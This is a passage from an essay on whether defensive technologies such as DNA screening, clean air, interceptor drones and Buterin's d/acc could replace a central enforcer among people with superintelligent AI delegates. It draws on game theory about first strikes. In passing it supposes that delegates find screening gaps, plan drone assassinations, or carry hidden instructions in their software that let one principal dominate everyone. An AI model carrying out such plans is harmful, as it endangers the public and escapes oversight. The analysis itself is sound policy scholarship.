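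Congress could extend the DNA screening rules to everyone, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* recommends. Foreign suppliers might then follow them to keep their American customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) considers this effect more promising than waiting for a treaty.

Lists of known dangers also miss new ones. In August 2026, researchers reported that AI had helped design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, not people (*Silicon meets DNA*, Hindustan Times). Since October, companies have been expected under the American standard to catch sequences whose function makes them dangerous, even if they resemble nothing on a list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that less than two weeks before the change, the government still hadn't issued its promised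 guidance on how to do this.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for 2030 of more than 80 percent of suppliers screening and 90 percent recognizing dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent screened and nine in ten of those caught a given dangerous order, 28 percent of suppliers would still let it through. The plan therefore also depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers would do so, and a delegate might be able to find out. Screening is useful against today's amateurs, but it would be a weak barrier to a principal whose delegate could build its own DNA-making machine.

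### Detecting and blocking an outbreak

Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage or swabs from travelers, which may reveal a germ before doctors recognize a new disease. Early detection matters most for infections that cause no symptoms for a long time. HIV spread for decades before doctors identified AIDS in 1981. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage although nobody there had become paralyzed, and the government offered children an extra vaccine dose. But they were looking for a familiar virus and already had the vaccine. Detecting an unknown virus is harder because its traces are a tiny part of the sample.

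Even a quick warning can also come after a pathogen has reached other countries. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the Covid virus on November 24, 2021, soon after they first sequenced it. Dutch laboratories later found it in a sample from November 19, five days before the report.

Respirators are the one defense that works even if nobody else cooperates. A well-fitted one with a good filter might let in 1 percent of the particles that carry a germ, but a wearer who takes it off for a tenth of her exposure breathes in about 11 percent. It therefore protects her much less if she has to eat lunch with her colleagues. Looser masks worn only some of the time protect even less. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) raised the use of cloth and surgical masks from 13 to 42 percent, and confirmed symptomatic Covid infections fell by about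 9 percent.

Clean air needs less discipline, because it protects people even if they do nothing. Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms and found at least 74 percent fewer Covid infections in those with strong mechanical ventilation than in those where teachers only opened windows. The classrooms may have differed in other ways, so the true effect could be smaller. Filters also remove airborne germs, and a portable one costs a household a few hundred dollars at most.

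Far-ultraviolet light kills germs in the air of an occupied room. Its wavelength is short enough that it barely penetrates the outer layer of skin. Eadie and colleagues (2022) used it to remove 98 percent of airborne bacteria from a room-sized test chamber within minutes. There is much less evidence that it prevents disease in ordinary buildings. The light also produces some ozone, an air pollutant.

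During a measles epidemic in 1941, William Wells found that about 13 percent of susceptible children caught the disease in Philadelphia-area classrooms with an older kind of ultraviolet lamp, compared with 54 percent in classrooms without lamps. Later trials in other schools found much smaller benefits, probably because children infected each other on buses and elsewhere. To get results like Wells's, a society would have to clean the air in most shared spaces, and somebody would have to persuade or compel the owners to do it.

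Vaccines can end a pandemic, but they take time. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Testing, manufacturing and approval took most of the year, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Superintelligent delegates would therefore speed up design the most, though it was already fast. They might shorten the other steps by predicting side effects or designing better factories, but a trial still has to wait for people's bodies to react.

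An international coalition of governments and foundations aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would be too late in the unchecked outbreak in the table. If respirators and clean air blocked half of transmissions, there would be a few thousand new infections in each round when the vaccine arrived, and health workers could try to vaccinate everyone around the infected people. This combination is the best reason to think that defense against engineered pathogens might not need a central enforcer, but it requires people to install and stockpile the equipment before an attack.

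### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form for its proteins and the same form for its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, but Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024) that it might infect people, animals and plants while escaping most of their natural defenses.

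Immune systems recognize many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check also depend on shape. Mirror bacteria might therefore spread through soil and water with little to stop them. Or they might starve, because much of the food in nature has the wrong shape for them. Adamala and colleagues think some could live on nutrients that have no mirror form, but nobody can safely test this outside a laboratory.

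Several of the defenses above would fail against such an organism. Standard sequencing relies on enzymes that can't read mirror DNA. Vaccines would probably work poorly, because the immune system has trouble cutting mirror proteins into the pieces it needs to produce strong antibodies. Respirators and filters should still work, since they trap particles whatever their chemistry, and ultraviolet light should damage mirror DNA too. But people couldn't wear respirators forever, and no filter would protect the world's crops and forests. Blocking transmission between people would also help less, because it doesn't stop a germ that lives in the ground.

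This makes mirror life a strong candidate for the exception Felix's argument for a monopoly needs. It is also much harder to make than an ordinary germ. Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that making it was at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. They recommended that nobody try and that funders refuse to pay for it. As long as making it takes a large project with rare components, governments can enforce a ban by watching a few laboratories. If delegates made it possible without such a project, the ban would have to cover everyone who had a delegate.

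### Whether drones can stop drones

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person directing each strike. Most drones in recent wars have followed a set route or had a pilot, but the costs of attacking and defending with them are a useful guide to the costs of autonomous weapons. Russia's main long-range attack drone, the Iranian-designed Shahed, explodes on impact. Robotics Press gives a rough estimate of $20,000 to $50,000 for its price. Ukraine's President Zelensky says that destroying one costs about $10,000 with Ukrainian methods and up to $4 million with American Patriot missiles, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting “Shaheds”*.

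If a Shahed costs $35,000, the defender spends about $114 for each of the attacker's dollars when using Patriots, and about 29 cents when using the cheaper methods. So whether the same drone favors attack or defense can depend on which method the defender uses. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the defending countries fired more than 800 Patriot missiles in three days during the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* puts the price of a Patriot missile at over $3 million, which makes the total at least $2.4 billion, although many of the missiles were presumably aimed at Iran's ballistic missiles.

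Ukraine responded with a small interceptor drone that chases and destroys the larger Shahed. The interceptor costs up to $3,000 on average, according to NV's *P1-Sun interceptors shot down over 3,000 Shahed drones in 2026* (2026). DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026) reports that interceptors destroyed 70 percent of the record 1,704 Shaheds that Ukraine brought down in January 2026. The share of incoming weapons that Ukraine stopped rose from 80 percent in December to 90 percent in March, according to Kossov's *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026).

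Russia then adapted. About a third of the drones in its mass attacks are now foam and plywood decoys, according to Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026). Russia also began using jet-powered Shaheds, which leave less time to react. In October 2026, Ukraine stopped 89 percent of ordinary Shaheds but only 66 percent of the jet-powered ones, according to Delo.ua's *Реактивні "Шахеди" змінюють ціну захисту*. A jet-powered Shahed is therefore about three times as likely to get through, so it gives Russia more damage for its money if it does the same damage as an ordinary one and costs less than three times as much. Zelensky says Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027, according to Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026).

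Drones can therefore stop drones, but the advantage shifts between attacker and defender within months. In a long war, a defense that stops 90 percent of drones still lets thousands through. Ukraine also has radars, trained crews and a national command, which cost far more than the interceptors. Delo.ua estimates that protecting one large industrial site costs $250,000 to $500,000 or more. Few principals could afford that, though a town could.

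### Danger to individuals

One person is harder to protect than a power station, because she moves and an attacker can wait until she is exposed. Small drones launched from nearby also leave almost no time to react. Attackers used drones against Venezuela's president in 2018 and at the home of Iraq's prime minister in 2021, and both men survived. Ordinary principals don't have presidential guards. Delegates could make such attacks easy by finding the victim, planning the route and flying the drone.

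Swarms make protection harder still. If a principal's guard drones stop 90 percent of attacking drones, a single attacker has a 10 percent chance of reaching her. If 20 come at once and the guards do equally well against each, the chance that at least one gets through is 88 percent. To keep that chance at 10 percent, the guards would have to stop 99.5 percent of attackers.

Walls and roofs stop many small drones, and a city could require every drone in its airspace to identify itself, then bring down any that don't. This would require a local authority with better equipment than any resident, but not a world government. Good defenses make a city safer even if the next city lacks them, whereas the protection from a ban on making germs depends on the next city having one too.

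Drones are much less likely than pathogens to devastate civilization because they don't reproduce. Killing 15 percent of humanity at one drone per victim would take 1.2 billion drones. Even at $500 each, they would cost $600 billion, and the factories would be very hard to hide. An attacker who built such an arsenal would look like a state preparing for war, and other groups would have time to respond.

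This reassurance would weaken if delegates could run factories that build more factories, or take over drones that other people already own. A wave of assassinations could also bring down a government without killing many people. Outside these cases, drones would mostly restore the condition Hobbes started from, in which people are roughly equal in their power to kill one another.

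## Whether defensive technology can replace an enforcer

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people should deliberately make defense easier in every field. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he calls this strategy "d/acc", where "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, provided they don't give more power to a central authority.

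### Defense without an authority

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explains the strategy by describing what happens when each part is missing. If people spread technology widely but don't favor defense, they live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes over permanently. If they build defenses but leave them under central control, the central authority may become the danger. If they try to stop technology altogether, whoever cheats gets ahead. Buterin largely agrees with Hobbes about a world where defense is hard. He expects a "war of all against all" followed by the rule of the strongest, and he wants to make defense easy enough to avoid both.

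He divides defenses into four kinds.

| Kind | What it protects against | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Weapons, and the shortages that follow an attack | Satellite internet, solar panels with batteries |
| Biological | Germs | Air filters, cheap tests, vaccines that people can make locally |
| Cyber | Attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is | Security chips, cryptography |
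| Informational | Deception, where people may disagree about who is deceiving whom | Prediction markets, and the Community Notes that users add to misleading posts on X |

He thinks people underrate sturdy infrastructure as a physical defense even more than they underrate missile shields. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than explosions and radiation. A town that can produce its own food and power is safer against many weapons, including some nobody has thought of.

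Defenses also spare people from having to agree on whom to punish. An air filter, for example, works without anyone deciding who released the germ. Buterin saw how hard such agreement is when he advised Gitcoin Grants, which funds projects that benefit the public. He proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's funding as well as to increase it, and many people hated the idea. He concludes that groups without a central authority find it much harder to deal with harmful behavior than to reward good work.

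### Mountains and freedom

Buterin argues that places that are easy to defend have developed freer institutions. Switzerland's mountains helped it keep a government that leaves much power to the cantons and referendums. Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, sheltered people who lived outside any state. He also cites the historian Sarah Paine's contrast between land powers and sea powers, which have water to protect them. He calls the open steppes of Eurasia the opposite of a political utopia.

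These examples fit his theory, but others don't. Japan is a group of islands, and the Tokugawa shoguns ruled it for more than 250 years through a rigid social hierarchy. Afghanistan's mountains have frustrated several invaders without producing a liberal government. Even in Switzerland, women couldn't vote in national elections until 1971.

*Ruggedness* (Nunn and Puga, 2012) tests part of the claim more systematically. It found that countries with rugged terrain are generally poorer, because hills make trade expensive. In Africa, however, it found that rugged countries are richer, apparently because the terrain had helped people escape slave raiders. This is good evidence that easy defense protects people from predators, but the paper measured income, not freedom.

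Terrain protects whoever controls the territory, including a tyrant. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect one of the most oppressive governments in the world by making the country dangerous to attack. A medieval castle protected a lord from his own peasants as well as from other lords. Buterin says he wants defense like Switzerland's rather than like the castles, so it matters a lot who owns the defenses. Delegates would be promising because every person would have one.

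The history provides much less evidence about living without an enforcer. Switzerland has police, courts and an army. Zomia is Buterin's only stateless example, and its hills protected people from kings and tax collectors but not from violent neighbors. James C. Scott, the political scientist whose book made Zomia famous, argued that its independence largely ended after the Second World War, when roads and aircraft let governments reach the hills. New technology can remove a defensive advantage, and delegates would change technology constantly.

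### What would make anarchy stable

Buterin isn't an anarchist, since he would have courts make people pay for harm done with AI. But his program suggests an argument that a society of delegates could do without a central enforcer:

1. People who attack for gain will stop if their attacks almost always fail.
2. Nothing will deter people who want mass death for its own sake, but good enough defenses will make them fail too.
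3. Every devastating attack has a defense that is affordable, deployed in time and independent of universal compliance.
4. These defenses don't let anyone dominate anyone else.

If all four premises are true, attacks may still kill people, but none will devastate civilization, and nobody will need an authority that can stop everyone.

The third premise is the hardest to establish. A defense can cost far more than the attack and still be affordable, as respirators are. But it has to reach people before anyone willing to use the weapon gets it. It must also work when some people refuse to take part, because among eight billion people some always will.

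Buterin illustrates the last condition with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears, and air filters in most buildings slow it down. About 60 percent of people also put on a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus, and stay home if they test positive. In the story, this ends the outbreak. Whether it would in reality depends on the virus. Suppose that people who follow the advice never catch or spread it, and that everyone mixes at random. The filters would then need to block only about 17 percent of transmission if each case would otherwise infect three others, but about 86 percent if each would infect 18, as measles can.

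The fourth premise is weaker than it sounds, because the same invention can help defenders or attackers depending on who has it. A vaccine that everyone can get is a defense, but if only the maker of a germ has it, she can release the germ without endangering herself. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that many nuclear powers describe their arsenals as defensive, and that one group can kill another by withholding a vaccine. Buterin's biological fund, Balvi, partly addresses this problem by insisting that the projects it supports be open source.

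Defenses are also unlikely to hold if one delegate becomes far more capable than the rest. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained why a small lead might grow. If two AIs both double in ability every year, one that starts 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead. But if better AIs also improve faster, the gap widens. If each round of improvement squares the ratio between them, a 10 percent lead becomes 21 percent after one round, and after five rounds the leader is 21 times as capable. Buterin has also seen that preventing dominance takes a lot of work. The share of Ethereum's network running on its most popular software fell from over 70 percent to under 45 percent, and he credits deliberate effort rather than the market.

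### One missing defense

A weapon with no defense would make the third premise false. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) considers "recipes for ruin", the simple methods of mass destruction that Krier would ban. He calls a recipe dominant if defending against it is extremely hard, no matter what else people have invented. His clearest example is an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He is more worried about tiny machines that copy themselves.

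Nielsen thinks d/acc is very sensible if no recipes for ruin exist. If they do exist, he calls d/acc a good start but says the only sensible policy is probably never to discover them. That policy would be very hard to follow in a society of delegates, because it would take an enforcer to keep eight billion delegates from researching certain subjects.

The more kinds of attack there are, the less likely it is that every one has a good defense. If each kind independently has a 95 percent chance of having one, the chance that all of them do is about 60 percent for 10 kinds and 8 percent for 50. The true odds may be better because a single defense, such as clean air, can work against many kinds of attack.

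Even if a few weapons turn out to have no defense, d/acc could reduce the number of threats an enforcer has to police. A society with clean air and secure software might need inspectors only for mirror life and a few similar projects. That would help only as long as such projects were hard to hide.

### Covering every weak point

Attackers can put all their resources into one plan, while defenders have to prepare for every plan an attacker might choose. In *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, Felix argues that spending on defense therefore has to grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, while spending on attack grows only linearly. An attacker can release two pandemics at once for much less than it costs to prepare for both. An attacker facing a missile shield can build more or faster missiles, or ship a bomb in a container to a port near Washington.

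Most combinations of threats don't need their own preparation. If every combination did, the defender's costs would grow exponentially with the number of threats, because ten threats can combine in 1,023 ways and twenty in more than a million. But clean air and secure software protect a person against a germ, a hack, or both together. Combinations are a special problem mainly when the threats require the same scarce resources, as two pandemics would both require hospital beds and vaccine factories.

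But defenders can lose even if growth is linear. Suppose an attack in an undefended field always succeeds, and each $1 billion spent on defense in a field halves an attack's chance of success there.

| Fields to defend | Total spending on defense | Attacker's chance in the weakest field |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 billion | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | $20 billion | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | $100 billion | About 1 in 1,000 |

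Defending five times as many fields costs five times as much, while an attacker still pays for only one attack. Defenders can keep up if their wealth grows as fast as the number of fields, and delegates might make people rich enough for that. But even rich defenders can't buy protection in a field that nobody knows about yet.

The best reply to Felix is to build defenses that cover many fields at once. For example, the local food and power supplies Buterin proposes would limit the harm from a war, a cyberattack or a pandemic without anyone having to predict which will come. They wouldn't prevent the deaths an attack causes directly, so they would help least against a contagious germ.

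### Getting the defense first

Buterin observes that a civilization's technology often causes problems that the next generation of technology fixes. Air pollution in London was once far worse than it is now, and the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. He stresses that people had to work for these successes. But they also had decades to do so, and the damage came slowly enough for them to notice and respond. Delegates might invent a weapon and its defense in the same year, but if the weapon came even a few months earlier, it could kill everyone before the defense was ready.

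The order of invention therefore matters. Bostrom advises holding back dangerous research and speeding up protective research, an application of the principle of differential technological development, which he proposed in 2002. Nielsen gives the example of long-range nuclear missiles, which would be much less dangerous if people had built an effective shield before many countries had the missiles.

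The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when an AI system first reaches some capability and when almost anyone can afford it. Society can use this time to prepare for dangerous capabilities, for instance by patching software or stockpiling protective equipment. Buterin guesses that anything possible on a supercomputer becomes possible on a laptop about five years later, but AISI estimated that open-weight models were only six to ten months behind the leaders in cyber ability. If installing air filters took two years, an eight-month buffer would leave people exposed for 16 months.

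An adaptation buffer also requires inequality, because someone has to have a new capability first and keep it from spreading while others prepare. If every principal got an equally capable delegate at the same time, there would be no buffer. To create one, someone would have to withhold each new capability from everyone's delegate, and whoever did so would have much of the power of a central enforcer.

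Some critics say superintelligence may be only about five years away, too soon for d/acc. Buterin replies that he would start with legal liability. If he became convinced that wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. One way is to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't exempt a favored army.

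This power would be much narrower than Leviathan's, because the three bodies could only slow everyone down together and couldn't single out an enemy. It would still be a central authority that intercepts dangerous work. Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps. The pause would also exempt consumer hardware, so it would no longer stop delegates once they could run well on laptops.

### Who pays for protection

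Many defenses are public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Nielsen's main complaint about the economics of d/acc is that Buterin wants more safety than profit-seeking companies will supply but doesn't say how to change the market. The makers of Covid vaccines received almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. He compares the problem to carbon emissions, which governments can put a price on, and mentions the possibility of taxing AI for the harm it does.

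Nielsen develops this into a broader proposal in *How to be a wise optimist*. Societies have become much safer over the past few centuries even as technology gave individuals more power, and he credits institutions and shared norms that got better at supplying safety. He wants people to find where institutions supply too little safety and reform them. He calls his approach "coceleration" because it speeds up safety along with capability, including kinds of safety that companies won't provide or will oppose.

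Buterin's answer is to invent better ways of funding public goods. Quadratic funding, which he helped develop, adds the square roots of people's donations to a project and squares the total. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100, but if 100 people give $1 each, it gets $10,000, and the other $9,900 has to come from another source. The method rewards broad support, but Buterin admits that it can also become a popularity contest in which people overlook obscure software that other projects depend on. In deep funding, his newer method, jurors compare how much two projects contributed to a third. AI models then fill in the comparisons that the jurors didn't make, and the models that best match the jurors' answers determine how the money is divided.

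Delegates might not need any of this if they could bargain instead, as they do in Krier's picture of the future. The economists Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson tested this idea in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (2000). They assumed that each person first chooses whether to join the negotiation, and that everyone who joins bargains perfectly.

Suppose 100 neighbors could buy an air-cleaning system for $2,950, and each would value it at $100. If they all shared the cost, each would pay $29.50 and come out $70.50 ahead. But anyone who stayed out would get clean air for free, because the other 99 would still buy the system. Neighbors could keep dropping out for this reason until only 30 were left. Each of the 30 would then pay about $98 and gain less than $2, and would stay only because the system wouldn't be worth buying for a group of 29. Everyone would rather be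 one of the other 70. If the neighbors all reason the same way and decide independently, each joins with a probability of less than 1 percent, and they almost certainly never buy the system.

Better negotiators don't solve this problem, because the bargaining in the model is already perfect. Delegates could instead pledge to pay only if everyone else does, so that nobody gains by staying away. The pledge works only if the others would really abandon the system if one person refused, even though buying it would still benefit them. Delegates that could bind themselves might make this threat believable. But the pledge would also give every person a veto, and among eight billion people somebody would use it. If the delegates allowed for a few million refusals, almost nobody's contribution would affect the outcome, and people would again gain by staying away.

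How much damage the holdouts cause depends on the defense. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer classified public goods by how individual contributions combine.

| What determines everyone's protection | A defense of this kind | Effect of a holdout |
|---|---|---|
| The total of all contributions | Cleaner air in a city's buildings | Slightly less protection |
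| The best single contribution | Designing a vaccine | None, if somebody else does the work |
| The worst single contribution | A ban on making a germ with no cure | No protection |

Bargaining is most likely to work for vaccine design, because a few rich principals or one large charity could pay for everyone. Cleaner air requires many contributors, and an ordinary tax would solve most of the problem. The authority that collects the tax doesn't have to be a central enforcer with the power to stop anyone, because it only needs to collect from most people most of the time.

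Hirshleifer illustrates the worst-contribution case with an island called Anarchia, where each family builds the section of a dike on its own land, and the sea comes in at the lowest point. Delegates could pay a poor family to build higher, or send someone to do the work. They could also pay a family that was holding out for money, though this would encourage others to hold out. But if a family wanted the island to flood, it would accept no offer from its neighbors. They would have to build a second dike behind its land or go onto the land without permission.

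## Security dilemmas and the incentive to strike first

A security dilemma arises when what one actor does to be safe makes others less safe. Many precautions have this effect, though some, such as raising one's section of a dike, do not. A principal who fears her neighbors might have her delegate look for weak points in their computers, or grow a pathogen to develop a vaccine against it. To them, she would seem to be preparing to attack. The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for a vicious circle in which each group gathers power to escape the power of others, who then prepare for the worst.

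Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that people in a well-run country can usually protect themselves without threatening their neighbours, for example by putting bars on their windows, but states often can't. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade, whatever the British intended. Good intentions only partly reassure other states, because leaders can change their minds and can't bind their successors.

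Jervis thinks the fear of being caught unprepared drives the security dilemma more than anything else. States can live with this fear because, as Hedley Bull also argued, they are much harder to destroy than people. A country that can survive a surprise attack has time to investigate a neighbor's suspicious behavior, but a principal who might not survive one has to act on the first ambiguous sign.

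### Jervis's four cases

The dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether people can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but everyone may be able to feel safe at once |
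| **Preparations look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, and others get a warning | Doubly stable |

Europe in 1914 was close to the doubly dangerous case, at least in its leaders' minds. They believed that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization, so both sides hurried. Their navies prepared to defend themselves instead, because everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns made an attack on a defended port hopeless. The same governments therefore behaved differently on land and at sea in the same crisis, which is good evidence for Jervis's theory.

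A delegate's defensive preparations are hard to tell from offensive ones, because the same abilities serve for research, defense and attack. Even protective equipment can be ambiguous. Jervis notes that in nuclear strategy, contrary to common sense, a state that shelters its people from retaliation becomes more threatening. The same is true of a household that keeps a vaccine to itself, so sharing defenses is one way for principals to show that their preparations are peaceful.

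Whether attack or defense has the advantage varies by field. Well-maintained software may eventually favor defense, which would let everyone feel reasonably safe. Delegates would start in the doubly dangerous case with contagious germs, because these favor attack.

### The decision to attack

Suppose two principals can each disarm the other with a surprise attack. The table gives one principal's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

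| Outcome | Without secure retaliation | With secure retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| Only she attacks | 8 | 3 |
| Only her rival attacks | 0 | 2 |
| Both attack | 2 | 2 |

Both principals would rather have peace. Without secure retaliation, a principal who thinks her rival will hold back with probability *q* has an expected payoff of 10*q* if she holds back and 8*q* + 2(1 − *q*) if she attacks. Holding back is best only if she thinks he is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If she puts the chance at 40 percent, she attacks even though she has no wish to harm him.

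The right-hand column describes a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. An attacker gains much less because the victim hits back, and the victim ends up no worse off than in an open fight. The expected payoff is now 2 + 8*q* for holding back and 2 + *q* for attacking, so holding back is better if there is any chance that the rival will do the same.

A person may be able to arrange only part of this. She could leave copies of her delegate in distant data centers with orders to avenge her, which would make attacking her more dangerous but wouldn't bring her back to life. The next table shows how this and other changes to the left-hand column affect the confidence she needs.

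| Change | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A shelter raises her payoff as a victim from 0 to 1 | 33% |
| Certain revenge cuts the attacker's payoff from 8 to 3, but victims still get 0 | 22% |
| Secure retaliation, as in the right-hand column | Any chance is enough |
| Plunder raises the attacker's payoff from 8 to 12 | No confidence is enough |

The shelter helps because it makes trusting someone less dangerous. Jervis gives the example of diplomats in the 1970s who proposed guaranteeing white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He expected the guarantee to persuade more of them to stay, because nobody would have to rush to leave before the others did.

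When plunder is possible, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) compares it to two gunslingers living without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone, and a sheriff would help them both a great deal.

The case for a central enforcer is weaker when there is no plunder to gain, because each party then wants to hold back if the other will. Fearon thinks two states in this position could solve the problem by talking. He cites Robert Powell, who argues that rational adversaries don't fall into the spiral that worried the economist Thomas Schelling, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack out of the same fear. Delegates could talk constantly and would rarely misunderstand each other, but Fearon's confidence is about small numbers of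 states.

### A hundred rivals

Suppose a principal has 100 rivals, any of whom could ruin her, and each decides independently whether to attack. To be 50 percent sure that none of them will, she has to be 99.3 percent sure of each. With 8 billion rivals, each one's chance of attacking would have to be below about one in 11.5 billion. Bostrom's 8,000 undeterrable people would make that 50 percent confidence impossible even if everyone else were a pacifist.

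This calculation assumes that one surprise attack could disarm every rival. If it could disarm only one, the attacker would still face the other 99. The table uses the original payoffs and assumes each rival is 99 percent likely to hold back. Her payoff is 0 if any rival she hasn't attacked attacks her.

| What she does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Holds back | 3.7 |
| Attacks all 100 at once | 4.2 |
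| Attacks one, and the others don't react | 2.9 |
| Attacks one, and each of the others becomes 95% likely to hold back | 0.05 |

If the other 99 don't react, the threat from them is the same whether or not she attacks the hundredth. She should therefore attack him only if he is more than 50 percent likely to attack her, just as if the others didn't exist. If her attack would halve the chance that the other 99 leave her alone, she gains from attacking him only if he is more than 86 percent likely to attack her.

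A large number of rivals therefore discourages ordinary attacks but rewards attempts to defeat everyone at once. A principal might try this with a germ that only she was immune to, or with a hidden instruction in software that most delegates use. If it worked, she would be the central enforcer. Protecting society from such weapons matters more than settling each quarrel between neighbors. The other 99 can also deter smaller attacks only if they learn who attacked, so an anonymous attacker might not be deterred.

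### Why rational parties fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided. Fearon therefore asks why rational leaders don't agree on the settlement they expect a war to produce. He considers three reasons: they have private information, they can't commit to a deal, or the thing they want can't be divided.

Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing explanation for war, because people can pay compensation, or take turns or draw lots, as Hobbes suggested. A principal who considered any compromise a sin would still be a problem, but the obstacle would be her refusal to compromise rather than the thing in dispute.

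Private information causes wars because each side knows its own strength best and gains by exaggerating it, or sometimes by hiding it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the Russians badly underestimated Japan's army. The Japanese had no good way to correct them, because the Russians would have dismissed boasts, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prepare.

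Delegates could hire a neutral AI to examine both sides' plans and report only the likely result. But they would also have more to hide. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, observes that a satellite can count an adversary's tanks but can't show what algorithms a data center is running. A neutral examiner would help only if neither side could conceal a second, better delegate. Superintelligence could therefore reduce this cause of war or make it worse.

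The inability to commit is the hardest of the three to remove. Suppose two principals dispute $1 million, and fighting would cost each of them $200,000. Neither will accept a settlement worth less than she could expect from a surprise attack.

| Chance that whoever attacks first wins | Least that each side will accept | Can they share $1 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $300,000 | Yes, with $400,000 to spare |
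| 60% | $400,000 | Yes, with $200,000 to spare |
| 70% | $500,000 | Only by splitting it exactly in half |
| 80% | $600,000 | No |

Even in the last row, both would gain more by taking $500,000 each than by fighting, but each could gain even more by accepting the deal and then attacking. Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common. European leaders had lived in peace for years with the weapons they had in 1914, so the advantage of striking first can't by itself explain why they went to war that summer. He thinks this advantage mainly narrows the range of possible deals, which makes other disagreements more dangerous.

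He considers fear of a rival's growing strength a more common cause. Suppose A and B dispute an income of $100,000 a year, and each values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's. The stream of payments is then worth $1 million. B has an even chance of winning a war today, which would cost B $200,000, so fighting is worth $300,000 to B. Next year A's chance of winning will rise to 60 percent. A could then demand $80,000 a year, because B would rather accept the remaining $20,000 than fight. Even if A gave up the entire income this year, peace would be worth only $280,000 to B, so B attacks now.

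A would gladly promise B half of the income forever to avoid this war, but would have a strong incentive to break the promise next year. Delegates that kept improving at different speeds would often put their principals in this position. According to the LessWrong post, a country with the only superintelligence would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, after which nobody could hold it to its earlier promises. A society of delegates could avoid such wars by keeping everyone's abilities growing at a similar pace or by finding a way to make promises binding.

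### When anyone can destroy anyone

The political scientist Morton Kaplan imagined a "unit veto system". In *Theoretical systems and political realities*, a 1958 review of Kaplan's book, Boulding explains that any member of such a system, however small and weak, can destroy any other before being destroyed itself. Boulding says that no such system had ever existed among states, but that the Colt revolver had produced something like it among people in the American West. A society of delegates with weapons that nobody could stop would be a much larger example.

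The safety of such a society depends on whether victims can retaliate. A revolver may deter an attacker who has to face its owner, but it doesn't help an owner who is shot in the back. A society whose members can each destroy any other could therefore fit either column of the game above.

Boulding suspected that cheaper ways to deliver destruction had already made a world state the only kind of state that could survive. Nearly seventy years later, there are almost 200 states. His prediction may have failed partly because the nuclear powers learned to protect their ability to retaliate.

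In the 1950s, both superpowers relied heavily on bombers at airfields that a surprise attack could have destroyed. Jervis remarks that the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable the bombers were, because they would have felt more pressure to attack first. Superintelligent delegates would recognize such a vulnerability at once, so they would feel that pressure.

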